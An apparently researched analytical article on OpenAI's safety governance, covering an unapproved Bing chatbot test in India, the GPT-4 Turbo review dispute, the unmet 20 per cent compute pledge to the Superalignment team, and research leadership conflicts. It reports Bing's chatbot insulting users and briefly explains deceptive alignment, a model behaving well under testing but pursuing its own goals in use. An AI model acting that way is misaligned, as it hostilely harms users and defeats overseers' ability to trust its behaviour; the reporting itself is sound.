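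The mistaken assurance damaged the directors' trust in what Altman told them. They would have accepted that a specialist panel had cleared a risky feature and moved on if Toner hadn't asked for proof. Nobody has linked the assurance to any harm to users. GPT-4 was still months from release, and the panel had time to finish its work.

### Microsoft's test in India

As McCauley left the same December meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Farrow and Marantz report that Microsoft had released an early chatbot there without completing the required safety review. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Farrow and Marantz that the matter "just was kind of completely ignored".

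Accounts differ on what Microsoft had tested. The company had been running chatbot trials in India for years, and in February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, "based on earlier models". The chatbot's code name, Sydney, was also several years old. So evidence that people in India were talking to Sydney in 2022 doesn't prove that they were talking to GPT-4.

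Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that Microsoft was testing the Bing chatbot publicly in November 2022 and that the chatbot's problems were already evident. Futurism reported that testers were complaining on Microsoft's own question-and-answer forum by late that month. When a user in India named Gupta suggested sharing screenshots of a conversation, the chatbot called this "a futile and desperate attempt" and added, "You are either delusional or paranoid," according to Fortune (2023).

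The claim that the version of Bing tested in India contained the then-unreleased GPT-4 became public in June 2024, in a New York Times story republished by the NZ Herald. Its source was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. He said some employees believed this, and colleagues had told him that Microsoft had not obtained the DSB's approval. Kokotajlo had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI, risking shares worth about $1.7 million to stay free to criticize it. But his claims were secondhand, and he put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent, so he was unlikely to judge a lapse leniently.

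Microsoft denied the claim. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said the company first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that this disputed claim was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the story. Outsiders had good reason to doubt him at that stage.

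Later reporting supports Kokotajlo. Hagey wrote in 2025 that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. Farrow and Marantz write of "an early version of ChatGPT", a looser description of a chatbot inside Bing. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) reported that Microsoft had since confirmed the use of GPT-4, but did not quote the confirmation. It also stated that OpenAI's leaders did not know about the test at the time, which seems inconsistent with the complaint that Altman kept it from the board.

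The timing also fits, since GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. A commenter on *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* guessed that Microsoft had taken the raw version and tuned it separately, which would help explain why Bing behaved so differently from the GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March. Shaw's reference to a "predecessor" panel is harder to explain, because Microsoft itself had dated the joint board's procedures to 2021.

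The evidence suggests that Microsoft ran a chatbot trial in India on older models for about two years, then added an early version of GPT-4 in 2022 without the DSB's approval. It is unclear how many people received answers from GPT-4, or whether Gupta was one of them.

Altman's role is uncertain too. In *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Hagey's reporting, the blogger thezvi wrote that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* states only that he failed to tell the board about it. Without a record of when he found out, this weaker claim is safer. He did have a reason to avoid confronting Microsoft, given how much OpenAI depended on it.

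OpenAI also seems to have been more cautious about Bing than Microsoft was. Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to the search engine. Microsoft went ahead despite warnings that reducing the inaccurate and strange answers might take time, according to the Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023). In this case, the commercial pressure came mainly from outside OpenAI.

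The known harm to users in India was some unpleasant conversations. The more serious problem was that the companies made too little use of the warning. When Microsoft launched its new Bing more widely in February 2023, the chatbot again became hostile and strange, and left the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose "deeply unsettled". Microsoft's Kevin Scott told Roose that such faults "would be impossible to discover in the lab", but Fortune noted that users in India had come across them months earlier. Microsoft then limited each conversation to five turns.

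Kokotajlo said the DSB learned of the India tests through reports of Bing's odd behaviour and did nothing to stop the wider launch. Shaw's statement suggests the DSB later approved that launch, but neither man described any penalty for the unapproved test. In Kokotajlo's experience, OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down.

Thezvi suggests a more lasting harm, in which conversations with Sydney ended up in the data used to train later models and may have affected them permanently. That is possible, but nobody has measured such an effect. The February launch also probably produced far more of those conversations than the test in India did.

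### The lawyer's opinion on GPT-4 Turbo

As OpenAI prepared to unveil GPT-4 Turbo at its November 2023 developer conference, Altman apparently told Murati that the model did not need safety approval, citing Jason Kwon, the company's general counsel. Murati asked Kwon about it on Slack, and he replied, "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression." Farrow and Marantz report the exchange, which they read about in the memos Sutskever sent to the independent directors.

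In a video deposition that the jury in *Musk v. Altman* watched on 6 May 2026, Murati said under oath that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not have to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said "No". She had checked with Kwon and confirmed that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, The Verge).

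Peters says only that the model was one of OpenAI's GPT models, but the conversation with Kwon about the DSB closely matches the Turbo dispute. If it is the same incident, the panel did review GPT-4 Turbo.

Molo, Musk's lawyer, took the opposite position in court the next day while questioning David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert on how nonprofits are run. Molo's premise was that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. According to The Mendocino Voice, Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour to give an opinion on facts that Molo still had to prove, so his answer is not evidence of whether the review happened.

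Sutskever could not settle the question either. One section of his memo was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". When he testified on 1 October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked him how he knew. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati and that he had never discussed the matter with Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. When Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, Sutskever said, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He had thought he knew at the time, but his knowledge was second-hand.

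He did not withdraw the accusation. Asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, and added that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". His memo does not independently support Murati's testimony, because he got his information from her. Of the three, only Murati has direct knowledge of whether the review took place. Her account makes her look conscientious, but she gave it under penalty of perjury. It is more likely than not that the panel reviewed the model.

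Kwon's message is the best independent evidence about what Altman told Murati. Kwon wrote it before the dispute became public, and he stayed at OpenAI as an executive, so he had no obvious reason to make Altman look bad. The message shows that Kwon did not recognise the opinion Altman had attributed to him, but Altman may have misread an offhand remark as legal advice without knowing he was wrong. Press accounts of Murati's testimony differ on whether he knew. Peters wrote that Altman lied to Murati, whereas Futurism's *Under Oath* reported that he had told her something "incorrectly".

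Murati saw a wider pattern. She testified that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Yet she had wanted him to remain chief executive, which makes it less likely that she invented the incident to get rid of him, although by 2026 she was running a competing company. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, was more sceptical and thought Murati's documents mostly made her own story more confusing.

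An OpenAI representative told Farrow and Marantz that the Turbo matter was "not a big deal". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Altman, at the trial, denied creating a "toxic culture of lying" and described himself as honest and trustworthy. No harm to users has been traced to the dispute, and if the panel reviewed the model, OpenAI is right that little came of it. But the review went ahead only because Murati checked what Altman had told her.

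Thezvi thought it would not have been "crazy" to skip the DSB for GPT-4 Turbo, but that misstating the lawyer's opinion was unacceptable. The model was an update of one the panel had already reviewed, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it needed another full review. Altman could have argued that it didn't, but he cited a legal opinion instead, which made the question sound settled.

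### Commercial pressure, bad communication or an untested process

Some former employees saw the lapses as signs that OpenAI was putting products first. The researcher Carroll Wainwright described a "continual slide toward emphasizing products over safety", and Leike made a similar complaint to directors after GPT-4's release. William Saunders, a research engineer who left in February 2024, told The New York Times that he had not joined OpenAI to "put things out into the world and see what happens". Each incident involved something that OpenAI or Microsoft wanted to sell or launch.

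The dates don't fit very well with the idea that ChatGPT's success caused these disputes. People in India were complaining about Microsoft's chatbot by late November 2022, so that test must have begun before ChatGPT came out on 30 November. Altman gave his assurance about GPT-4's features within about a month of the launch, before OpenAI had sold any ChatGPT subscriptions. Only the Turbo dispute clearly belongs to the period of rapid growth, and that model probably did go through review. The incidents therefore show that commercial plans were already putting pressure on safety review by the end of 2022, but they are weak evidence that the pressure increased afterwards.

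OpenAI also waited about seven months after it finished training GPT-4 to release it, and spent much of that time on testing. It paid 50 outsiders to attack the model and urged Microsoft to slow down, which it would have had little reason to do if it cared only about speed.

The newness of the review process explains more. All three disputes concerned cases where people could disagree about what needed approval: a new feature, a limited test in one country and an updated version of an existing model. Microsoft's rule that a model needs review before its first release or use in a product appears to cover the India test, but the company published the rule almost a year later. In the same month, OpenAI said it had learned "valuable lessons" from reviewing GPT-4 but did not say what they were.

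Unclear rules can explain a missed review, but not why Altman gave people wrong or incomplete information about one. Murati described her criticism of him as "completely management related", which supports the view that the problem was poor communication. But in all three cases, the mistake or omission made it easier to go ahead. If these were all innocent mistakes, one might expect some of them to have made the reviews sound less complete than they were.

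That pattern is suspicious but not conclusive, because the people who recorded these incidents were looking for reasons to distrust Altman and would not have saved a screenshot of him asking for an unnecessary review.

The evidence is strongest on what Altman told his colleagues and weakest on the claim that OpenAI knowingly released something dangerous. The first problem alone was serious for the directors, because they could not weigh a product's benefits against its risks without knowing whether anyone had reviewed it. McCauley wrote to her fellow directors that the board "should be increasing its level of scrutiny".

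OpenAI had already announced in October 2023 that it was working on a broader set of safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. It published them that December, a month after Altman's dismissal and return. A new advisory group would send its safety reports to both executives and the board, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). Executives would still decide whether to release a model, but the board could now reverse their decision.

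## The promise of a fifth of computing power for safety research

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for months before releasing it in March 2023. Even so, Hao and Warzel report that many of the company's alignment researchers were uncomfortable with how quickly it had launched the model and built it into other products, and that they considered their own safety work on the model insufficient.

After the release, Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, wrote in an e-mail to the board, quoted by Farrow and Marantz, that OpenAI "has been going off the rails on its mission". In his view, the company put product and revenue "above all else", followed by making models more capable, with alignment and safety third. He also worried that companies such as Google were learning from OpenAI to release products faster and ignore safety problems.

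Leike wrote this more than a year before he left for a competitor and sent it to directors who could act on it, which makes it stronger evidence than most later recollections. It is still the opinion of a manager who wanted more for his own team, and his ranking came without figures for staff or chips. He ranked product work above research, and research on more capable models above safety. When alignment researchers ran short of resources in the following months, those resources could therefore have gone to either product work or research on more capable models.

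### From a prize to an in-house team

Altman had been talking about spending heavily on alignment for some time. In late 2022, four computer scientists published a paper prompted partly by fears of deceptive alignment, in which an advanced model behaves well during testing but pursues its own goals once people are using it. Weeks later, Farrow and Marantz report, Altman e-mailed one of the four, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, to say that he was increasingly worried about the problem and was thinking of committing $1 billion to it, possibly as a prize for researchers around the world. The student had heard "vague rumors about Sam being slippery", but the offer persuaded him to take leave from his degree and join OpenAI.

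In several meetings in spring 2023, Altman stopped mentioning the prize and argued for a team inside OpenAI instead. An internal team had advantages, since OpenAI's own researchers could use its chips and study unreleased models that outsiders could not. But managers could reassign the chips whenever something else seemed more urgent, while a company cannot easily take back money it has put into a prize fund.

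An internal team also gave worried researchers a reason to stay. OpenAI had already lost Dario Amodei and several colleagues to Anthropic, and losing another group would have been damaging. Leike later told Farrow and Marantz, "It was a pretty effective retention tool."

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, with Leike and Sutskever in charge. Most of the existing alignment team joined it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the two leaders wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, could arrive within the decade and might cause human extinction. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling it and admitted that they might fail.

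At the time, OpenAI usually had people judge a model's answers and then trained the model to produce more of the kind they preferred. This works as long as the judges can tell a good answer from a bad one. But someone reviewing a long, advanced program might approve it without noticing that it does something dangerous, and the training would then reward the model for writing it.

Leike and Sutskever wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use huge amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To train it, they would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and study whether good behaviour on tasks people could check carried over to tasks they couldn't. They would also automate the search for bad behaviour and signs of trouble inside the model, and train some models to be misaligned on purpose to see whether their tests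 caught the worst cases. Nearly all of this required training or running large models, so the team needed chips as much as it needed researchers.

### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. Farrow and Marantz estimate that this compute was potentially worth more than $1 billion. According to AIwire, Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

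The promise's wording is imprecise. "Secured to date" ties it to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company added chips. "Secured" might also include capacity that OpenAI had reserved but not yet received. "Over the next four years" gives a period but no schedule.

OpenAI also promised the computing power to the alignment problem as a whole, not just to the new team. Leike and Sutskever called the team the company's "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute", including by applying the new methods to products. OpenAI could therefore argue that some alignment work elsewhere in the company counted towards the 20 per cent. It could not count everything it called safety, because the two men had distinguished the team's work from making ChatGPT safer and preventing misuse.

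The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date" when it described the promise, so its readers could have thought it covered a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI would acquire by 2027.

Leike and Sutskever signed the announcement as its authors, so they are partly responsible for its vague wording. They also had the most to gain from a fixed schedule. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), one person familiar with the team's work said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 per cent.

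### Why researchers had to compete for chips

ChatGPT's growth had already taken chips from researchers. Managers had reason to keep favouring the product, because users who got no answer would notice at once and might cancel their subscriptions, while nobody outside the laboratory would know if an experiment waited another week. Setting aside a fifth of the chips for research that might produce useful results in four years would have meant turning customers away.

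Alignment researchers also had to compete for chips with colleagues in the Research division who were building more capable models. OpenAI sold better models to customers and promised them to investors, so these colleagues had a strong claim on the chips even when their work brought in no money for months.

The company divided computing power among its teams in a budget it revised every quarter. Between revisions, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, for new projects. The Superalignment team had to go through the same process, Kahn reports. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the chips but had not set them aside in a reserve that the team's leaders controlled.

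### What the team received

Kahn spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said it never received anything close to 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Senior managers routinely refused its requests for flex compute. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

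It is harder to blame the product side alone because McGrew helped run the Research division, and some of the chips he refused Leike's team may have gone to other researchers. Farrow and Marantz report that members of the team believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this. The team knew which requests its managers had refused, but nobody has published a record of who got the chips instead.

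Farrow and Marantz give the only figures. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told them that it received between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips".

Some of the same people may have spoken to both publications, so the reports can't be counted as ten independent sources. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both. OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements let it take back shares that departing staff had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Kahn's sources could not have been sure of that, and they had little to gain personally from exaggerating.

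The team did produce some research with the computing power it had. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one, as a small-scale version of people controlling a superintelligence. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas, though it is impossible to say how much those ideas would have achieved.

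### How far OpenAI fell short

The promised share was 20 per cent, and 1 to 2 per cent is between a twentieth and a tenth of that. If the full promise was worth $1 billion, the simplest calculation suggests the team received roughly $50 million to $100 million in computing power. That was still a lot by the standards of earlier research, at least six times what all of OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2017.

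However, the two percentages may refer to different totals. OpenAI promised a share of the computing capacity it had in July 2023, while the people who estimated 1 to 2 per cent were probably thinking of its capacity when they worked there. If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and later tripled that to 300, 2 per cent of the new total would be 6 units, or 6 per cent of the old one.

The missing schedule makes an even bigger difference. According to Kahn's source, the promise could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 to 2 per cent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The table compares these possibilities using the imaginary 100 units.

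| Meaning of the pledge | Owed in the first year | Share delivered if capacity stayed at 100 units | Share delivered if capacity tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent in every year | 20 units | 5 to 10 per cent | 15 to 30 per cent |
| 5 per cent a year for four years | 5 units | 20 to 40 per cent | 60 to 120 per cent |
| 1 to 2 per cent a year at first, most of it in year four | 1 to 2 units | roughly all | more than all |

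The last column is too favourable to OpenAI, because the team existed for less than 11 months and capacity would not have tripled on its first day. If the 1 to 2 per cent figure was based on a count of chips, the team's real share of computing power was lower, since old chips do less work than new ones.

Most readers of the announcement would have expected the team to have a fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 capacity. OpenAI probably delivered a tenth of that amount or less, and less than a third even if its capacity grew very quickly. OpenAI could say it had planned to deliver most of the computing power in the last year of the four-year project, but that would have been too late for most of the research, and OpenAI closed the team before the end of the first year.

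Murati's reported answer also weakens that defence. According to Farrow and Marantz, when Leike complained to her about the shortage, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If OpenAI had planned to deliver the chips later, she could have said so. Farrow and Marantz do not name their source for the conversation, and Murati may have been speaking with hindsight, after demand for ChatGPT had grown. But if she meant it literally, OpenAI had recruited and retained researchers with a promise it could not keep.

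She had a reasonable practical point. The Superalignment team had about 25 members when it closed, or roughly 3 per cent of the 770 people who worked at OpenAI in November 2023. Giving them a fifth of the company's chips would have forced large cuts elsewhere, which OpenAI's leaders could have worked out before they announced the figure.

No figure is available for the alignment team's share of computing power before July 2023. The evidence shows that OpenAI failed to deliver a large promised increase, but not that safety researchers lost computing power they once had.

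### The resignations of May 2024

Five of Kahn's sources said the team found it harder to get chips after Altman's dismissal and return. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, never came back to work after Altman returned. Some press reports said he was leading the team remotely, but people familiar with its work told Kahn that he had no access to the team and played no part in running it. They considered him the only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power.

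Another source told Kahn that the problems had been there from the beginning. The two accounts could both be right, since the team may have been short of chips from the start and received even fewer after losing Sutskever, its most powerful member. If so, his break with Altman may explain the later decline better than ChatGPT's growth does.

Leike also clashed with Altman in February 2024, after The Wall Street Journal reported Altman's plan to raise $5 trillion to $7 trillion for a chip-making venture. Many employees learned of the plan from the newspaper. Altman told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in", and Leike sent a message urging him not to suggest falsely that they had approved the plan, according to Farrow and Marantz.

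Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. On 17 May Leike wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a phrase Goldman and Kahn (2024) quoted in part in their headline, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the previous few months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

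Although Leike soon joined Anthropic, his complaint closely matched the one in his e-mail to the directors. His reference to "the past few months" also fits the accounts of a shortage that worsened after Altman's return.

OpenAI told the remaining members of the Superalignment team that it was closing the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike on X, thanking him and writing that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work" as its models became more powerful. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put much more effort into testing models it was already developing than into theories about how to control later ones. Altman and Brockman did not explain in their reply what had happened to the 20 per cent.

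Safety researchers continued to leave that summer, as did the co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16 during the year. He had left OpenAI in April, so he must have learned the later figure from others, and the count depends on which jobs he included. Even if his figures are somewhat off, a drop of nearly half in a few months is too large to treat as ordinary turnover.

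### Campbell and the AGI Readiness team

Five months after closing the Superalignment team, OpenAI also broke up the AGI Readiness team. According to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024), the team's leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving, and OpenAI spread the other members across different teams. The team had studied the risks of AGI and how the company and the world should prepare for them. It was especially concerned that a few companies might end up controlling the bulk of the most capable AI, The Mendocino Voice reported.

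When he left, Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He added that whether the company was on track to be ready in time was a different question.

The AGI Readiness team mostly did policy research, which needs very little computing power, so competition with ChatGPT for chips cannot explain why OpenAI closed the team. Brundage's departure is a more obvious reason, although OpenAI could have appointed someone else to lead it.

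Rosie Campbell had worked closely with Brundage. Her first job at OpenAI was helping to set safety rules for outside programmers who used its models. Lopatto (2026), who covered the *Musk v. Altman* trial for The Verge, wrote that Campbell started on the Applied side and moved to research because she found policy and AGI readiness more interesting.

When Campbell left in late 2024, she thanked the company in a Slack message for supporting "slightly weird" policy research and wrote that it broke her heart a little that she saw no place to continue it there. She accepted that growth brings change, but some of the shifts "over the last ~year" had unsettled her, as had the loss of so many people who had shaped the culture. Her timing places those shifts around or after Altman's return in November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's launch.

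Musk's lawyers called her to testify on 7 May 2026. She described OpenAI's shift towards products and said it would be "difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work", meaning the work of the closed safety teams. She had also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. The Mendocino Voice reported that she learned of both closures at the end of 2024. That date must be wrong for the Superalignment team, because Kahn reported its closure in May of that year.

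Some of Campbell's testimony helped OpenAI. The company had offered members of the closed teams a chance to find other jobs there, and she chose to leave because none of the openings matched the work she wanted to do. She also acknowledged under cross-examination that AI companies needed computing power to develop commercial products, but added that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", The Mendocino Voice reported.

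Leike would probably have disagreed with Campbell, since he resigned partly because his team could not get enough chips. Much of the difference comes from their jobs, because Leike's researchers had to train and test large models while Campbell's colleagues studied policy. She also understood OpenAI's mission as making sure that AGI benefits people, whoever builds it, and had reminded colleagues in her farewell message that the mission was "not simply" to build AGI.

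OpenAI's lawyer asked Campbell whether she had any idea how she had ended up in the courtroom, and withdrew the question when Musk's side objected. Lopatto thought it was a fair question, because Campbell had never been an executive or director and had not witnessed any decision about Musk's donations. That limited her value to the lawsuit, but her experience as an ordinary employee in both divisions is useful for judging how OpenAI changed. She had no first-hand knowledge of the Superalignment team's requests for chips.

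Lopatto also found it hard to take an AGI readiness team seriously, because she thought it had become clear by 2024 that AGI was not possible. OpenAI could hardly make that argument, since it had listed "AGI focus" first among the values on its careers page a year before it closed the team.

### Does safety research need its own team?

Altman and Brockman called for "harmony of safety and capabilities", and there is a reasonable case for spreading safety staff among the people who build the models. Those people see a new model's faults first and can fix them before release. A separate team may end up studying older models on older machines, as the Superalignment team apparently did. It can also encourage everyone else to treat safety as somebody else's job.

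Leike and Sutskever accepted part of this argument when they wrote that many teams would have to contribute. A former employee told Farrow and Marantz that Sutskever warned a staff meeting that nearly everyone at OpenAI would have to switch to safety work within a few years.

The arrangement works best for faults that current models already have. A group preparing a release has good reason to fix whatever customers will notice. It has much less reason to study how a model several years away might deceive its makers, and delaying that study doesn't delay the release. Supporters of a separate team want to protect such long-term research from the product schedule.

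Being a separate team did not protect Superalignment. OpenAI had publicly promised it resources, and one of its leaders was a founder, the chief scientist and, until November 2023, a board member. The team still had to ask other managers for chips, and they could refuse. A smaller amount of computing power under its own control might have been more useful to the team than the promise of 20 per cent.

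Moving safety researchers into other teams could have worked if they had continued their research there. OpenAI has not published an account of what the 25 members of the Superalignment team did next. Kokotajlo's count and Campbell's departure suggest that much of the long-term work either stopped or left OpenAI with the people who did it. Kolter's figure of about 200 safety staff in 2026 is consistent with this, because safety staff can include people who test current models and monitor their use.

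OpenAI told Farrow and Marantz that it continued to invest in safety and would keep changing how it organised the work. When the reporters asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, which means preventing catastrophes that could wipe out humanity, a company representative answered that this was "not, like, a thing". He may not have known the term, but Altman was also vague when they pressed him for specifics, saying that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

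## The dispute over who directed research

Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder and a board member, but the Superalignment team he led with Jan Leike had to ask other managers for chips. By 2023, five people had a say in what OpenAI's researchers worked on: Sutskever, Mira Murati, Bob McGrew, Greg Brockman and Jakub Pachocki. It was not clear from their titles who made the final decisions, and both Sutskever and Murati came to blame Sam Altman for the confusion.

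### Five people with a say

Sutskever had the oldest claim to directing research. According to TIME, he was research director when OpenAI started in 2015. Two years later he read a Google paper proposing the Transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. Farrow and Marantz report that he ran down the hall and told his fellow researchers, "Stop everything you're doing." OpenAI went on to build its GPT models on the Transformer. The laboratory was small enough that he could change its direction without much formal authority.

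In 2023, Murati, the chief technology officer, oversaw research as well as product and safety. McGrew, the vice president of research, answered teams' requests for extra computing power. Brockman, the president, reported to Murati, according to thezvi's summary of Keach Hagey's reporting. But he was also a founder and chaired the board, so Murati was supposed to manage someone who could vote on whether to remove her boss.

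Pachocki had worked at OpenAI since 2017, and by November 2023 he was director of research. OpenAI credits him with leading the development of GPT-4 and OpenAI Five, the system that beat professional Dota 2 players. Leading GPT-4 gave him a strong claim to help decide what came next. The model behind his rise finished training in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, but it was worth far more to the company once millions of people were using the chatbot.

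While Pachocki gained influence, Sutskever spent more time on safety. It is hard to tell whether one change caused the other. Sutskever may have left a gap that Pachocki filled, or he may have turned to safety partly because others were taking over the work he used to lead.

### Sutskever's turn towards safety

In OpenAI's early years, Sutskever thought that fears of an AI catastrophe were legitimate but remote, a former employee told Farrow and Marantz. He had always expected AGI to arrive eventually, but around the time of the Superalignment team's struggle for chips, he grew much more worried as he came to believe that it was close. The former employee described him as "getting super safety-pilled".

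Sutskever had spent most of his time making AI more capable, but now he spent half of it on safety. Briefly's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Turned on Sam Altman*, which quotes Karen Hao's 2025 article in The Atlantic, recounts that he began a sentence to colleagues with "Once we all get into the bunker", and a researcher interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. Hao's article opens in the summer of 2023, according to Slashdot's digest of it.

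The bunker remark comes from one researcher's memory, and Sutskever may have been partly joking. His warning that nearly all staff would soon have to switch to safety work, "or else we're fucked", was more practical. A company of several hundred people could not have made that switch and kept launching something new every few weeks.

Hao and Warzel, writing in The Atlantic, linked Sutskever's growing concern about the nonprofit's mission to Altman and Brockman's encouragement of more commercialisation. But he told colleagues that his view had changed because AGI was near. If he was right, that was mainly because of research he had led, so he could have become just as frightened in a laboratory that sold nothing. ChatGPT may still have contributed indirectly, because its success made rivals move faster and gave everyone less time to prepare.

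Sutskever's new priorities also made Altman's character matter more to him. He told another director that he didn't think Altman should have "his finger on the button". Altman's tendency to tell people what they wanted to hear would have been a nuisance at an ordinary software company, but Sutskever thought Altman would soon control the most powerful technology ever built.

### The quarrel over Pachocki

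According to thezvi's summary of Hagey, Altman promised both Sutskever and Pachocki that they could direct the company's research, and OpenAI lost months of productive work to the resulting confusion. thezvi does not explain how, but the likely reason is that each believed he could choose the next large training run, so either could reopen a decision the other had already made. Such a run ties up much of a laboratory's computing power for weeks or months.

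Sutskever gave a less detailed version under oath in October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, read from Sutskever's memo to the independent directors, which said the episode involved Altman "lying, undermining Mira, undermining Ilya, and pitting Jakub against Ilya". When she asked what the lie was, Sutskever answered that Altman had been telling him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run".

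Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had seen that as lying. Sutskever's lawyer objected and threatened to end that line of questioning, and Eddy moved on. Sutskever therefore never explained what Altman had promised, when he had promised it, or how Sutskever knew what Pachocki had heard.

Most of the material in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, but he was part of this quarrel and knew firsthand what Altman had told him. He also had no financial reason to attack Altman in 2025. He still held OpenAI shares, which had risen in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. He did have a personal grievance, because he believed Altman had undermined him in favour of a younger colleague. Some of Altman's defenders told Farrow and Marantz that Sutskever had simply wanted Altman's job and failed to get it.

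Hagey's account gives some support to Sutskever's testimony. He said he had not spoken to her for her article, so she must have learned of the two promises from someone else. But that person might have read his memo or heard the story from him, in which case both accounts come from Sutskever.

The timing makes it hard to blame the dispute on ChatGPT. Thezvi writes that Sutskever started looking to replace Altman at the time of these promises. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he confirmed at the trial that he had been considering this for at least a year before the vote. If both accounts are right, the quarrel had begun by about the time ChatGPT came out. However, thezvi was condensing a longer story and may have combined separate events.

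Sutskever also had older reasons to distrust Altman. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes a September 2017 e-mail in which he and Brockman questioned why Altman wanted to be chief executive. They told him that they had not been able to "fully trust your judgements" because they didn't understand his "cost function", a machine-learning term for the quantity a system tries to make as small as possible. They meant that they could not tell what he was after. Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Elon Musk, reported that month that Altman had also lost a lot of trust in the two men and found their messages "childish at times".

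### An earlier fight over the same job

Years before the Pachocki episode, Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever complained in his memo that Altman had not taken a firm position, and explained under questioning that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected Amodei's conditions. Sutskever thought the conditions were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright, though he admitted he did not know exactly what they were.

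Farrow and Marantz describe a similar pattern from the period when Altman was becoming chief executive. Amodei and other researchers were unhappy with Brockman, whom some of them found abrasive, and with Sutskever, whom they generally considered principled but disorganised. Altman assured some of the researchers that Brockman would have less authority. Without telling the researchers, he also agreed with Brockman and Sutskever to resign if both ever thought it necessary. Altman disputes this description and says he took the job only because others asked him to. Brockman says the agreement was informal and that Altman had insisted on it for unselfish reasons.

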